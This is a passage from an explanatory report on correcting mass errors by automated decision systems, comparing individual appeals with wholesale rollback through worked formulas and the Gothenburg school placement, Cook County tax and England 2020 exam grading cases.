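# Individual appeals and wholesale rollback after an automated system fails at scale

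## Mass errors from one system and the remedies for them

Public bodies and companies use automated systems to decide who gets a benefit, who owes a debt, what grade a pupil receives and which job applicants a recruiter sees. Some of these systems follow a written rule, and others use a statistical model trained on past cases. One system handles thousands of people, so one fault can produce thousands of wrong decisions before anybody notices. This happened with England's exam grades in 2020, the Australian welfare debt scheme known as Robodebt, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

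Once the fault is found, there are broadly three ways to correct the decisions. Each person can contest their own case, a court or compensation scheme can settle the claims of a whole group, or the organisation can withdraw the system and cancel all its decisions. Individual appeals leave errors in place for people who do not contest them, while cancelling everything also cancels the correct decisions. Much of the choice depends on how many errors would go uncontested and how many correct decisions would be cancelled.

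### Correlated and independent error

Errors are independent when a mistake in one case doesn't make a mistake in another more or less likely, as when one caseworker misreads a payslip and another, in a different office, mistypes a date of birth. Correlated errors share a cause, such as a faulty rule or model, so they affect many people at once.

A system that makes scattered errors can have the same average error rate as one that fails all at once. If errors are independent and the error rate is 5%, a batch of 1,000 decisions contains 50 errors on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7, so nearly every batch has between 30 and 70. Now suppose that a single shared fault has a 5% chance of making all 1,000 decisions wrong, and that otherwise every decision is right. The average is still 50, but the standard deviation is about 218, because each batch has a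 95% chance of containing no errors and a 5% chance of containing 1,000.

Most real systems lie between independent and perfectly correlated errors. If the errors in any two decisions have a correlation of ρ, the variance in the number of errors is the independent figure multiplied by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, where N is the number of decisions. With 1,000 decisions, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 7 to 23, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 69. A correlation too weak to notice in a handful of files can therefore account for most of the variation in a large caseload.

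By the same arithmetic, an appeal is a weak check if it goes back to the same model or to a second copy of it. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes simulated betting markets in which the forecasters were copies of one language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Ten copies had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten got 67.6% of its questions right, no better than the 70.2% that a single copy got.

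### Three remedies and four tasks

An *individual appeal* is one affected person's request for a review of the decision about them. The *appeal rate* is the share of affected people who appeal, and the *overturn rate* is the share of appeals that succeed.

*Collective redress* is one proceeding or scheme, such as a class action, that settles the claims of a whole group. Compensation can be a *fixed payment*, which is a standard sum that needs little or no proof of individual loss, or it can be set by *individual assessment* of each person's evidence. How easily claims can be grouped depends on the fault. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) notes that the scale of AI tools makes claims easier to combine, while their personalisation makes it harder. A rule that miscalculates everyone's income in the same way gives everyone the same complaint, but a model that weighs hundreds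 of traits may have gone wrong for different people for different reasons.

*Wholesale rollback* combines *system rollback* and *blanket reversal*. System rollback means taking a system or version out of service and returning to an earlier version or process. Blanket reversal means cancelling or replacing all decisions of a given kind without examining each one. An organisation can do either without the other, and often rolls back the system while leaving old decisions in place.

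Anyone designing a remedy wider than a single appeal also has to decide who belongs to the *affected group*, the people who might have received a different decision without the fault. A narrow definition excludes people with good claims, while a broad one leads to *over-correction*, which means reversing correct decisions or compensating people the fault did not harm.

Remedying a mass error can involve four separate tasks: stopping the system, undoing its past decisions, compensating people for later losses, and correcting records held by others. Suppose a benefits agency's software wrongly tells people that they owe money. Switching the software off prevents new demands but leaves the old ones in force. The agency can undo those by cancelling the debts and refunding the payments, but a claimant who sold a car to pay, or who fell behind on the rent and lost a tenancy, would still need compensation.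 A credit agency, a landlord or another government department may also still have a record of the debt, because the agency shared its data before it found the fault. A successful appeal usually undoes one decision and leaves the system running. Wholesale rollback stops the system and undoes its decisions, but does not by itself compensate people for later losses.

Official standards make some of the same distinctions. Under the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's guidance *Getting it right*, British public bodies should return people to the position they were in before the failure, or compensate them if that is impossible. Where appropriate, they should do the same for others who suffered from the same failure, whether or not those people made a formal complaint. The companion page, *Putting things right*, lists changing a decision, revising published material, revising procedures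 and paying compensation as different remedies. It bases payments for financial loss on what the complainant has demonstrably lost. In this report's terms that is individual assessment, which is slow when there are tens of thousands of complainants.

European consumer law also separates orders to stop a practice from redress, such as compensation or a refund. Under the EU's 2020 directive on representative actions, which EUR-Lex's *Consumer protection* summarises, a designated body can seek an order against a trader's practice without proving that any individual consumer lost money. Redress entitles consumers to benefit without each bringing an action, but those the body represents cannot also sue the same trader individually over the same cause.

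### How many errors appeals correct

The argument for appeals is that the affected person often knows a decision is wrong when the decision-maker does not. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argued that a right of appeal lets society use that knowledge cheaply, because the higher tribunal hears only the cases that people bring to it. Appeals can work well for scattered errors.

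American law applied the idea to mass government decisions. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before officials cut off a person's welfare payments, and court-like procedures then spread through government agencies. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, describes the premise that decisions will be more accurate if people have the rights they would have in court, but finds that mass adjudication has still struggled to be accurate enough. Soon after *Goldberg*, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw had argued that fair hearings would not be enough and that agencies needed a system of quality assurance, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025).

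A short formula shows the difficulty. Let N be the number of decisions, e the share that are wrong, a the appeal rate among the people wrongly treated, and w the overturn rate for their appeals. Appeals then correct

N · e · a · w

errors. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions and 60% are wrong. Of the 60,000 people wrongly treated, 5% appeal, which makes 3,000 appeals, and 80% of those succeed. Appeals correct 2,400 errors and leave 57,600.

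That is 4% of the errors, which equals a times w regardless of the number of decisions or the error rate. Better tribunals would help only a little, because even if every one of those appeals had succeeded, the share would have risen only to 5%. To correct half the errors at the same overturn rate, more than 62% of the wrongly treated would have to appeal. The next section covers the evidence on how far real appeal rates fall short of that.

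An 80% overturn rate covers only the cases that people appealed. An agency may cite it as proof that its appeals process works, even though 19 in 20 victims never used that process. Critics may also mistake it for the whole system's error rate, but the people who appeal are not a random sample.

The formula leaves out one benefit. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, point out that individual challenges can uncover systemic errors. When errors are correlated, this could be worth far more than correcting the single case, because one well-investigated appeal may expose the rule that harmed everyone else. That requires somebody to ask why the decision was wrong, and an appellant who gets their money back has little reason to. Shavell (2010) notes that appellants may not gain from a reversal in the way that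 society would.

Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* distinguishes more sharply between complaints that a machine got a person's facts wrong and complaints that the machine itself is badly calibrated. The essay favours a right of appeal based on the second kind and enforced through mandatory audits or an ombudsman, because individual complaints give a partial and possibly distorted picture of how a tool performs.

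### When blanket reversal does less harm

Blanket reversal corrects every error in the group, including those of people who would never have appealed. Its price is the right decisions that it cancels. Let H be the harm of an uncorrected error and C the cost of reversing a correct decision. If the organisation relies on appeals, the expected harm per decision is e(1 − aw)H, the errors that survive appeal. If it reverses everything, the expected cost is (1 − e)C. Reversal is better when

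e(1 − aw)H > (1 − e)C,

or, after rearranging, when e exceeds C / (C + (1 − aw)H).

If aw stays at 0.04 and an uncorrected error is three times as bad as a wrongly cancelled decision (H = 3C), the threshold is 1 / (1 + 0.96 × 3), or about 26%. In the worked example, 60% of decisions are wrong, so blanket reversal does less harm. It wrongly cancels 40,000 decisions, for a total harm of 40,000C, while relying on appeals leaves 57,600 errors uncorrected, for a total of 172,800C.

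The threshold depends much more on the ratio of harms than on the appeals process, at least while few people appeal.

| Harm of an uncorrected error | Threshold if appeals fix 4% of errors | Threshold if appeals fix 50% |
|---|---|---|
| H = C | 51% | 67% |
| H = 3C | 26% | 40% |
| H = 10C | 9% | 17% |

With H = 3C and no appeals, the threshold would be 25%, and an appeals system that fixes 4% of errors raises it by less than a percentage point. Disputes are usually over the sizes of H and C. Wrongly demanding thousands of pounds from a poor household is plausibly many times worse than letting someone off a debt they did owe. Where the decision certifies that a person is safe to do something, such as drive a lorry, C may be larger than H, which would put the threshold above 50%.

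To apply the condition, the organisation must also know e, which it can estimate fairly quickly. Properly re-examining a random sample of 400 files would measure an error rate near 60% to within about five percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish it from 26%. The organisation can also reverse only part of the group. Suppose the 100,000 decisions divide into 60,000 with an error rate of 90% and 40,000 with a rate of 15%, which still averages 60%. Reversing only the 60,000 over-corrects 6,000 cases instead of 40,000, and leaves 6,000 errors to the appeals process. With the same values as before, the total harm falls from 40,000C to about 23,300C.

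The formula is a first approximation, and some of what it omits can change the answer:

- **Administrative cost.** Hearing 3,000 appeals costs more than issuing one instruction to cancel, but if the organisation must then decide all 100,000 cases again by hand, reversal is the expensive option.
- **Delay.** An appeal won after three years counts as a full correction here, although much of the harm may already have happened. A blanket reversal that takes years to agree has the same defect.
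- **Scarce goods.** Cancelling a debt takes nothing from other claimants. Giving back a university place or a job may push out someone else, who then has a grievance too.
- **Unequal harms.** H is an average. If the people hit hardest are also the least able to appeal, the 4% of errors that appeals correct will represent less than 4% of the harm.
- **Appeals that wrongly succeed.** Psyche's essay gives the case of wealthy parents who object to low grades that their children deserved, and win. If 5% of the 40,000 rightly treated people appealed and one in ten of them succeeded, appeals would create 200 new errors alongside the 2,400 they fixed.

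Blanket reversal also requires a replacement decision, and the condition depends on the unstated assumption that the replacement is correct. An older process brought back in a hurry also makes errors.

### One model in many organisations

The faults discussed so far each belonged to one organisation, but many organisations can rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, call this *algorithmic monoculture*, a term borrowed from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a region planted with one crop. They find that monoculture can lower the quality of decisions even when the algorithm has not failed. In their model, two firms take turns to hire from one pool of candidates, and each can use its own evaluator or a shared ranking that is more accurate. Under fairly general conditions, both firms rationally choose the shared ranking,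 yet on average they hire worse candidates than if each had kept its own evaluator, because the firm that picks later gets no fresh judgement of who is left.

A person wrongly refused by one decision-maker gets no help from going to another that uses the same system. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this problem by dividing the observed share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants independently, one applicant in a thousand is wrongly refused by all three. If all three use the same model on the same data, one in ten is, and the ratio is 100. In the paper's experiments, sharing training data reliably raised the ratio, while building on the same foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks) gave mixed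 results.

Real hiring data show a milder version. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. Some of this overlap arose because 42 of the vendor's models served more than one employer. But when the researchers ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of the models, every applicant passed at least 52. A negative recommendation is not necessarily an error, and the study did not test whether the vendor's scores predicted good work.

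Estimates of this kind depend on what independence is assumed to look like, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) reports that measured monoculture can virtually disappear under a different assumption. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan also object to the underlying worry about monoculture. They argue that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm, and that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and remove. The argument about numbers holds for jobs but not for fraud accusations or debt demands, where no quota limits how many people a faulty model can flag.

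Easier detection matters for remedies because a supplier can withdraw a shared model from all its customers at once. Reversing the decisions is harder, because each customer holds its own and a successful appeal to one doesn't change the decisions of the others. A replacement model may also make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Errors coincided more often among more accurate models. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten models from ten providers on invented job candidates and found that 17.3% of the candidates were disfavoured by at least nine of the models. Much of that agreement probably reflected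 qualifications, but the figure was 20.1% for candidates over 40 and 14.5% for younger ones. An employer that replaces one of these models because of how it treats older applicants could easily find the same fault in a competitor's model.

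## Who appeals, and which errors appeals leave in place

On 30 April 2020 Gothenburg, Sweden's second-largest city, posted school placements for the autumn on its website. In earlier years administrators had assigned places by hand, using spreadsheets. This time the city used software, and hundreds of children were placed in schools across the river that divides the city, about an hour's journey away. Other children were not given a place at a school they could see from their kitchen window.

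Charlotta Kronblad, a former lawyer who researches digital transformation at the University of Gothenburg, was one of the parents. She describes the case in *Algorithmic Rule* (2025), a book from the European think tank FEPS. She also sued the city, so she writes as a litigant as well as a researcher, but the city's own announcements support much of her account.

### A straight line across a river

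Under Swedish law, children go to the school their parents chose unless that would keep another child from getting a place at a school near home. A city that ranks children by distance has to measure the walking or cycling route. Gothenburg's software measured in a straight line, so a school across the water could count as close even if the only way there was a long detour. About a hundred children from Majorna, a central district, got places at Lindholmen, which is near on the map but takes a tram, a bus and a boat to reach.

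The city's auditors later found that the software also gave too little weight to parents' choices and held wrong addresses for some schools. Headteachers and the software's developers had warned the school authority about the straight-line setting, but the authority made only a few spot checks before publishing the placements, because it worried that administrators who saw the results might be tempted to alter individual decisions.

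The errors then spread, because a child sent across the river took a place at a school there, and a child who lived near that school had to go somewhere else, possibly taking a third child's place. In an article for FEPS (2025), Kronblad writes that every initial error multiplied several times in this way.

There is no agreed count of the children affected. *AI and Algorithms in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), a Stockholm School of Economics notice for one of Kronblad's seminars, gives over 1,000 out of 12,000 placements. The Swedish member of parliament Anders Ådahl says over 1,400 in *En rättssäker digital offentlighet*, a parliamentary motion on the rule of law in digital government, but cites no source.

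The city's statistics allow a rough check. In 2020, 13% of pupils got none of the schools they asked for, up from 4% the year before. If 4% is the normal rate, the excess is 9% of 12,000, or nearly 1,100 children. The city warns that the two years are hard to compare because families could list five schools in 2020 and only three in 2019. But a longer list should have made pupils more likely to get a school they listed.

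It may be impossible, even in principle, to count exactly how many children were placed in the wrong school. The software assigned all the places at once, and many different allocations would have been lawful. Whether a child is in the wrong school can therefore depend on which lawful allocation is used for comparison.

### Who got a new place

By 20 May, three weeks after the placements came out, the city had counted about 875 appeals, according to its announcement *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan* (Göteborgs Stad, 2020). If all of these came from the roughly 1,560 pupils who had got none of their choices, more than half of that group appealed, compared with the 5% assumed in the previous section's worked example. Separately, about 2,500 families had asked for a transfer, which anyone can request for any reason.

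The city's announcements that spring and summer do not include the number of successful appeals, but they describe a correction that did not depend on appealing. Officials reviewed the placements of pupils about to start year 4, whether or not they had appealed, so that both groups would get equal treatment. A pupil qualified for a new offer if the family had not asked for the assigned school and it was too far from home. The limits were about 2 km for the youngest pupils, 4 km for years 4 to 6, and 8 km for years 7 to 9. About 70 pupils in year 4 got offers first. Göteborgs Stad's *Grundskoleförvaltningen är klar med ansökningar om skolbyten* (2020) reports that by early July the city had issued about 500 new decisions across all years to pupils who lived too far away or had some other right to a new place.

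This review could reach children whose parents never complained. But the city counted children as affected only if their school was beyond a set distance, and the fault had also harmed children within the limits. If the straight-line error sent a pupil starting year 7 to a school seven kilometres away instead of the local one, that pupil did not qualify, because the limit was eight kilometres.

Families in that position could ask for a transfer, but transfers depended on vacancies. Of the roughly 2,100 requests that the city decided in July, about 500 led to an offer and 1,600 were refused, many because the schools were full. Officials had promised in May that no pupil would lose a place they wanted to keep. The promise protected thousands of children, but it also meant that a misplaced child could move only into a place that was vacant or that someone gave up.

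Case-by-case decisions can leave errors in place even when correcting them all would hurt no one. Suppose Anna has the place Björn should have, Björn has Clara's, and Clara has Anna's. All three schools are full, so an official who takes the requests one at a time refuses them all. Moving the three children together would put each in the right school. The city handled its transfer requests as a batch, so it could have looked for such exchanges, but its stated rule made every transfer depend on a vacancy.

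In the article for FEPS, Kronblad writes that about 700 children had to spend all of junior high school at the wrong school. Together with the 500 new decisions, that suggests the city corrected around four in ten of the errors. This estimate is rough, because the two figures do not cover quite the same pupils and families could turn the offers down. Many people in Gothenburg asked for a new place, but the city had run out of places, so victims staying silent was not the main reason for the low number of corrections.

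The alternative was to cancel all 12,000 placements in May and run the software again with walking distances. That would have been the least disruptive time to do it, because no child had yet started at the new school. It would still have taken places from some of the 78% who had got their first choice. Once the autumn term began, it would have meant moving children out of classes they had already joined.

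### The lawsuit against the system

In May 2020 Kronblad sought the blanket reversal by asking the Gothenburg Administrative Court to review the legality of the software and of the city's whole process for using it. She did not ask for a different school for her son. She argued that if the code was unlawful, all the placements were too, and the city would have to allocate them again.

She argued that the decisions were fully automated, which was unlawful for Swedish municipalities until July 2022. She also argued that the software ignored parents' preferences and used straight-line distances. She had asked for the code in about 20 emails and never received it, so she submitted statistics on where children had gone and argued from them how the algorithm must have worked.

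The city replied that the software had only supported decisions made by staff. It offered no evidence for this, and the court did not ask for any. According to the judgment, Kronblad had to "disprove the claims of the authority" and prove that software, not municipal officials, had made the decisions. An analysis of the results did not meet that standard, and only the city had the code that might have met it.

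The court could have ruled differently. Kronblad points out in FEPS that it had its own duty to investigate and could have ordered the city to produce the code. Swedish courts also sometimes shift the burden of proof when only one side has access to the evidence. The administrative court of appeal refused to hear her appeal. While her application was before the Supreme Administrative Court, the city's auditors published a report finding that the decisions had been automated and that the distances were wrong. She submitted it as new evidence, but the court refused leave to appeal without giving reasons, so no court examined whether the software was lawful.

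A victory would have come late in any case. The auditors reported in March 2021, when the children were well into the school year.

### Why one person's file rarely shows a shared fault

Many proposals for automated decisions would give each person an explanation or a copy of their own file. In Gothenburg that would have helped some families and misled others. An explanation sent to a family in Majorna might have included the distance to the school at Lindholmen, and any parent who knew the route would have seen that the number was wrong. A family who lived close to Lindholmen, and whose child lost a place there to the child from Majorna, would have found no mistake in their own file. It would have held the right address, the right list of choices and a roughly correct distance, and it would have accurately listed the school as full. The mistake was in the Majorna child's file, which they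 had no reason to look at.

The second family also could not tell bad luck from a fault. Even in the year before, 4% of pupils got none of their choices, so a single disappointing placement was weak evidence of a fault. Comparing results between pupils is far more informative. In a class of 25, the chance that five or more pupils get none of their choices is about 0.3% if the rate for each is 4%, and about 22% if it is 13%. These figures overstate the strength of the evidence because they treat each pupil's result as independent, which is not true of classmates who live on the same streets. Still, parents discovered the fault in roughly this way. On the evening of 30 April, parents in Kronblad's son's class were phoning one another and found that the software had assigned the class to eight schools, with four children from the same block placed in four different ones.

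Few people affected by a mass error can identify the others affected and compare results. Benefit claimants and job applicants mostly do not know one another, and only the organisation has the complete set of results. Gothenburg did not even tell parents that it had used software.

Some shared faults are visible in a single case. In another placement dispute, Förvaltningsrätten i Göteborg (2024), the same administrative court, found that the school board had used "guarantee places" as its first criterion, although the rules it had adopted did not allow this. The board had relied on the criterion in its own reasoning, so the court only had to compare it with the rules. A court can do the same with any fault that appears in the written decision, but a wrong distance measure inside the software does not appear there.

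Even so, some recent law gives more weight to individual explanations. Colorado's 2024 act on automated decisions required an impact assessment when an organisation deployed a system, every year after that, and within 90 days of a substantial change. The state replaced the act in May 2026 (Liu, 2026, *Fairness Drift*). The new version takes effect in January 2027. It drops the assessments and centres on notice, explanation of adverse outcomes and human review. Under it, someone in the position of the child from Lindholmen would get an accurate explanation of a decision caused by an error in somebody else's case.

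### When appeals add errors

In his Psyche essay, the legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that an individual right to human review can make matters worse. He draws on research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954. Adding human review to even a simple statistical tool, he writes, tends to produce more mistakes, because reviewers overrule the tool when it was right. He grants that some systems are so bad that people do better, but in his example, staff working with Michigan's fraud-detection software still made false findings in about 44% of cases.

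Whether his warning applies depends on the error rate. In the previous section's formula, appeals correct N · e · a · w errors. Let b be the appeal rate among people whose decisions were right, and v the share of those appeals that wrongly succeed. Appeals then create N · (1 − e) · b · v new errors, and they do net harm when

(1 − e)bv > eaw.

Suppose that 10% of people appeal whether or not the decision was right, that reviewers correct half the wrong decisions they see, and that they spoil 5% of the right ones. For 100,000 decisions the results are:

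| Share of decisions that are wrong | Errors corrected | New errors | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 475 | 225 more errors |
| 60% | 3,000 | 200 | 2,800 fewer errors |

Appeals break even at an error rate of about 9%. Huq's warning is therefore strongest for a system that works well, where most appellants have no real grievance. After a mass failure, reviewers would have to be very bad to do net harm, and the better objection is that appeals leave most of the errors uncorrected.

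His other worry, about who benefits, remains as the error rate rises. He expects families with more money and confidence to appeal more often. Appeals also leave errors in a person's favour in place. If a grading model marks pupils at wealthy schools too generously, their families can contest the grades that seem too low and keep the ones that are too high. Appeals could then widen the gap between these pupils and others even if every ruling was correct.

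An outside review in Gothenburg found that parents, managers and politicians had all put improper pressure on the caseworkers who handled school placements, according to Göteborgs Stad's *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (2020). Instructions changed during the work, so staff did not treat all cases alike, and the city may have favoured some pupils when it added capacity at particular schools. But the reviewers checked a sample of cases and found no pupil who had wrongly gained a place through pressure. The review is evidence that people applied pressure and that the process was open to it, but it does not establish how often the pressure worked.

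### Property tax appeals in Cook County

Property tax in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, provides a better test of Huq's worry. An assessor values each home, and the owner's tax bill depends on that value. For years the county had assessed cheap homes at a higher share of their market price than expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes paid tax at a higher effective rate. A new assessor took office in 2018 and replaced the old township-by-township formulas and undocumented manual adjustments with a machine-learning model. The office began using it in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023.

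Liu compares areas that already had the new model with areas still waiting for it. In Chicago, the reform removed about half of the bias against cheaper homes. Before the reform, a home 2.7 times as expensive as another was assessed about 35% lower relative to its price, and afterwards the gap was about 19%. For a $200,000 home, that could lower the tax bill by about $660 a year. The typical error in assessed values fell from 40% to 28%. The estimated change in bias is somewhat uncertain and falls just short of conventional statistical significance in one of Liu's two main specifications.

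Owners can appeal their assessments, but Liu gets nearly identical estimates of the gain from the new model using the values before and after appeals. If owners of expensive homes had used appeals to win back what they lost under the new model, the gain would have been smaller after appeals.

Liu's estimate counts against the strongest version of Huq's claim, in which appeals by the well-off undo a fairer system. But because it measures a change, it doesn't rule out a weaker version, in which appeals favour the well-off without undoing the reform. If appeals favoured expensive homes by the same amount before and after the reform, the reform's effect would look the same with or without appeals, and final tax bills would still favour the rich in both periods.

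Cook County also had a kind of error that appeals are poorly suited to fix. Part of the old unfairness came from assessing expensive homes too low, and an owner who pays too little tax has no reason to appeal. The owner of a cheap home may not appeal either if the assessment looks close to what the home would sell for, since the unfairness is visible only in comparison with other people's assessments. The county reduced this unfairness by replacing the model for everyone.

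### Reading an overturn rate

People who appeal are not a random sample, so the overturn rate can be far from the error rate. To see how far, suppose that reviewers never make mistakes, so that every appeal against a wrong decision succeeds and every other appeal fails. The overturn rate is then

ea / (ea + (1 − e)b),

which depends on the error rate and on how much likelier wronged people are to appeal than others are. Call that ratio k, so that k = a / b. An overturn rate of 80% fits any of these systems:

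| How much likelier wronged people are to appeal (k) | Share of all decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 89% |
| Equally likely | 80% |
| 10 times as likely | 29% |
| 100 times as likely | 4% |

The overturn rate is the same in the first and last rows. In the last row, the system is right 96% of the time and the appeals process works as intended, because nearly everyone who appeals has a good reason. In the first row, the system fails badly and the people it wrongs are the least likely to appeal, which could happen if the errors fell mostly on people who were ill, in debt or unable to read the letter.

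A low overturn rate is also a poor guide to how many decisions were wrong, because reviewers who check a decision against the same faulty rule that produced it will uphold it. In Gothenburg, officials could also refuse a well-founded transfer request because the school was full.

### What people want from a right of appeal

Because of these weaknesses, Huq prefers audits of the whole system to individual appeals. Auditors would ask whether a tool's design made a high error rate likely, who bore the errors, and whether the designer could justify the design choices given the best technology available.

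European law kept an individual right of appeal in the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018. People subject to certain fully automated decisions can demand human intervention and contest the result. Brazil's 2018 data protection law also lets people request a review.

The case for an individual right rests partly on accuracy, since people know facts about themselves that a decision-maker lacks, and partly on detecting faults. Gothenburg is good evidence on detection, because parents spotted the problem within hours and the auditors confirmed it almost a year later. Huq is right that complaints give a distorted picture of a system, but here they led to the audit, since the auditors were responding to media attention and the media had got the story from the families.

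The remaining argument is about dignity. Someone who loses a job or a school place may want to put their side to a person who has to answer, whether or not the decision changes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested whether people feel this way. They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. The systems varied randomly in six ways: who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether it offered an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, human review after a rejection, and an independent audit for bias.

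Every safeguard made a system more attractive, to different degrees:

| Feature | Increase in the chance of choosing the system |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | 28.5 percentage points |
| A human involved in the decision | 27.2 |
| Human review after rejection (appeal) | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

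Most surprisingly, Wang and colleagues found that people valued an appeal almost the same amount whether the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants or 30%. Someone who cared only about reversing mistakes should value an appeal about three times as much at the higher rate. With an average effect of 15.6 points, that would mean a rise from roughly 8 points to 23. They could rule out a change of more than 3 points in either direction.

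That fits the dignity argument but does not prove it. Participants may have doubted that appeals work in a system that makes so many mistakes. They may also have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was more accurate than its stated error rate. The choices were hypothetical, and appealing was free and involved no forms or months of waiting. Participants did not learn how often appeals succeeded. Even the best system on offer wrongly rejected one qualified applicant in ten, so the experiment cannot show what people would want from a system that rarely made mistakes.

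The low value people put on audits is more a political problem for Huq's proposal than a refutation of it. Audits could correct far more errors than appeals do, but an organisation that replaced appeals with better audits might still seem less fair, because an audit gives a rejected applicant no way to challenge the decision.

### What audits leave undone

Audits can also criticise errors without getting them corrected, as happened in Gothenburg. In March 2021 the city's auditors issued the more serious of their two grades of formal criticism against the school board (Göteborgs Stad, *Stadsrevisionens granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad*, 2021), but most of the affected children stayed in the schools they had been assigned.

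The city improved the process for later pupils, but this did little for the children placed in 2020. In *Skolval 2020* (2020), Göteborgs Stad promised clearer rules and better planning of places. In 2021 the share of pupils who got none of their choices fell to 5%, according to the city's *Beslut om skolplacering i förskoleklass och grundskola* (2021).

The timing of an audit can also mislead the auditor. In Cook County's southern suburbs, the bias against cheaper homes shrank by nearly a fifth while the assessor's 2017 values were still in force, because prices had risen faster in cheap neighbourhoods than in expensive ones. An audit at the end of that period would have recorded an improvement that the assessor did not cause. When the new model took effect there in 2023, fairness did not measurably improve. Liu concludes that auditors should schedule audits by market movements instead of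 the calendar.

Several proposals in Ådahl's motion would link individual cases to system-wide correction. Whoever runs an automated system would have to prove that it works correctly, which would have reversed Kronblad's position. The motion also asks the government to investigate letting courts review a system as well as a single decision. When one person won in court, the public body would have to examine the algorithm behind the decision and offer to correct the other decisions it had affected, including those that nobody appealed.

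The last of these addresses a problem that appeals have left unsolved elsewhere. Australian tribunals, for example, ruled against individual Robodebt debts while the scheme carried on. Correcting every case together works best where the remedy is money, which a government can pay to everyone at once. Gothenburg would still have had to find several hundred school places in time for the children to use them.

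## The reversal of England's 2020 exam grades

A shortage of school places limited how many errors Gothenburg could correct, but an exam board can raise one pupil's grade without lowering anyone else's. On 17 August 2020, four days after A-level results came out, the authorities in England stopped relying on the statistical model that had produced them. Every pupil got the grade their teacher had submitted, unless the model's grade was higher. About 184,000 of that year's 275,000 A-level students had at least one grade raised without having to appeal.

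English pupils take GCSEs at 16 and A-levels at 18, and universities make many of their offers conditional on A-level results. When the pandemic reached Britain in March 2020, the exam regulator, Ofqual, advised ministers to hold the summer exams with social distancing or to delay them, and suggested calculated grades only as a third option. Its chair, Roger Taylor, gave MPs this account that September in the Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020). Ofqual had also warned that adjusting teachers' estimates fairly would be "challenging, if not impossible". The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled the exams and told Ofqual to keep the distribution of grades close to that of earlier years.

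### How the model produced a grade

For each pupil in each subject, schools submitted the grade the pupil would most likely have got and the pupil's rank among everyone taking the subject there. The teachers' grades were generous and would have put 37.7% of A-level entries at grade A or above, compared with 25.2% in 2019, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Ofqual trusted the rankings more, and for large classes its model used the rankings but not the grades.

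For A-levels, the calculation had five main stages:

1. The exam boards took the school's results in the subject for 2017 to 2019 and worked out what share of pupils had reached each grade or better.
2. Using national data on how GCSE results relate to A-level grades, they predicted what those past pupils should have got and what the 2020 class should get.
3. They added the difference between the two predictions to the school's past results, so a class with better GCSEs than its predecessors got better grades. If some pupils had no GCSE record, the adjustment shrank in proportion.
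4. They turned the percentages into whole numbers of pupils and gave out the grades in rank order.
5. They placed each pupil on a notional mark scale, then set national grade boundaries so that each subject's results matched a prediction for the whole country.

For each grade, the first three stages amount to

P = c + r(q − p),

where c is the share of the school's past pupils with that grade or better, p is the prediction for those past pupils, q is the prediction for the 2020 class, and r is the share of pupils with GCSE records.

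Take an invented history class of 20, at a school where 60 pupils took the subject in the previous three years. Of those 60, 20% got an A or better. Their GCSEs implied 22%, while those of the 2020 class imply 27%, and 80% of pupils have GCSE records. The model therefore predicts 20 + 0.8 × (27 − 22) = 24% at A or above. In a class of 20 that is 4.8 pupils, which rounds to five. With similar adjustments at the other grades, the class might come out like this:

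| Grade or better | School's past results | Model's prediction | Pupils, by the model | Pupils, by their teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 5% | 7% | 1 | 2 |
| A | 20% | 24% | 5 | 7 |
| B | 50% | 54% | 11 | 13 |
| C | 80% | 84% | 17 | 19 |
| D | 95% | 97% | 19 | 20 |
| E | 100% | 100% | 20 | 20 |

Eight of the 20 pupils get one grade lower than their teacher submitted. The pupil ranked seventh, for example, drops from an A to a B because the school has only five grades of A or above to give. The pupil ranked last drops from a D to an E because the model predicts that 3% of the class, or 0.6 of a pupil, will get an E. What these two pupils wrote that year affected the calculation only through the teacher's ranking.

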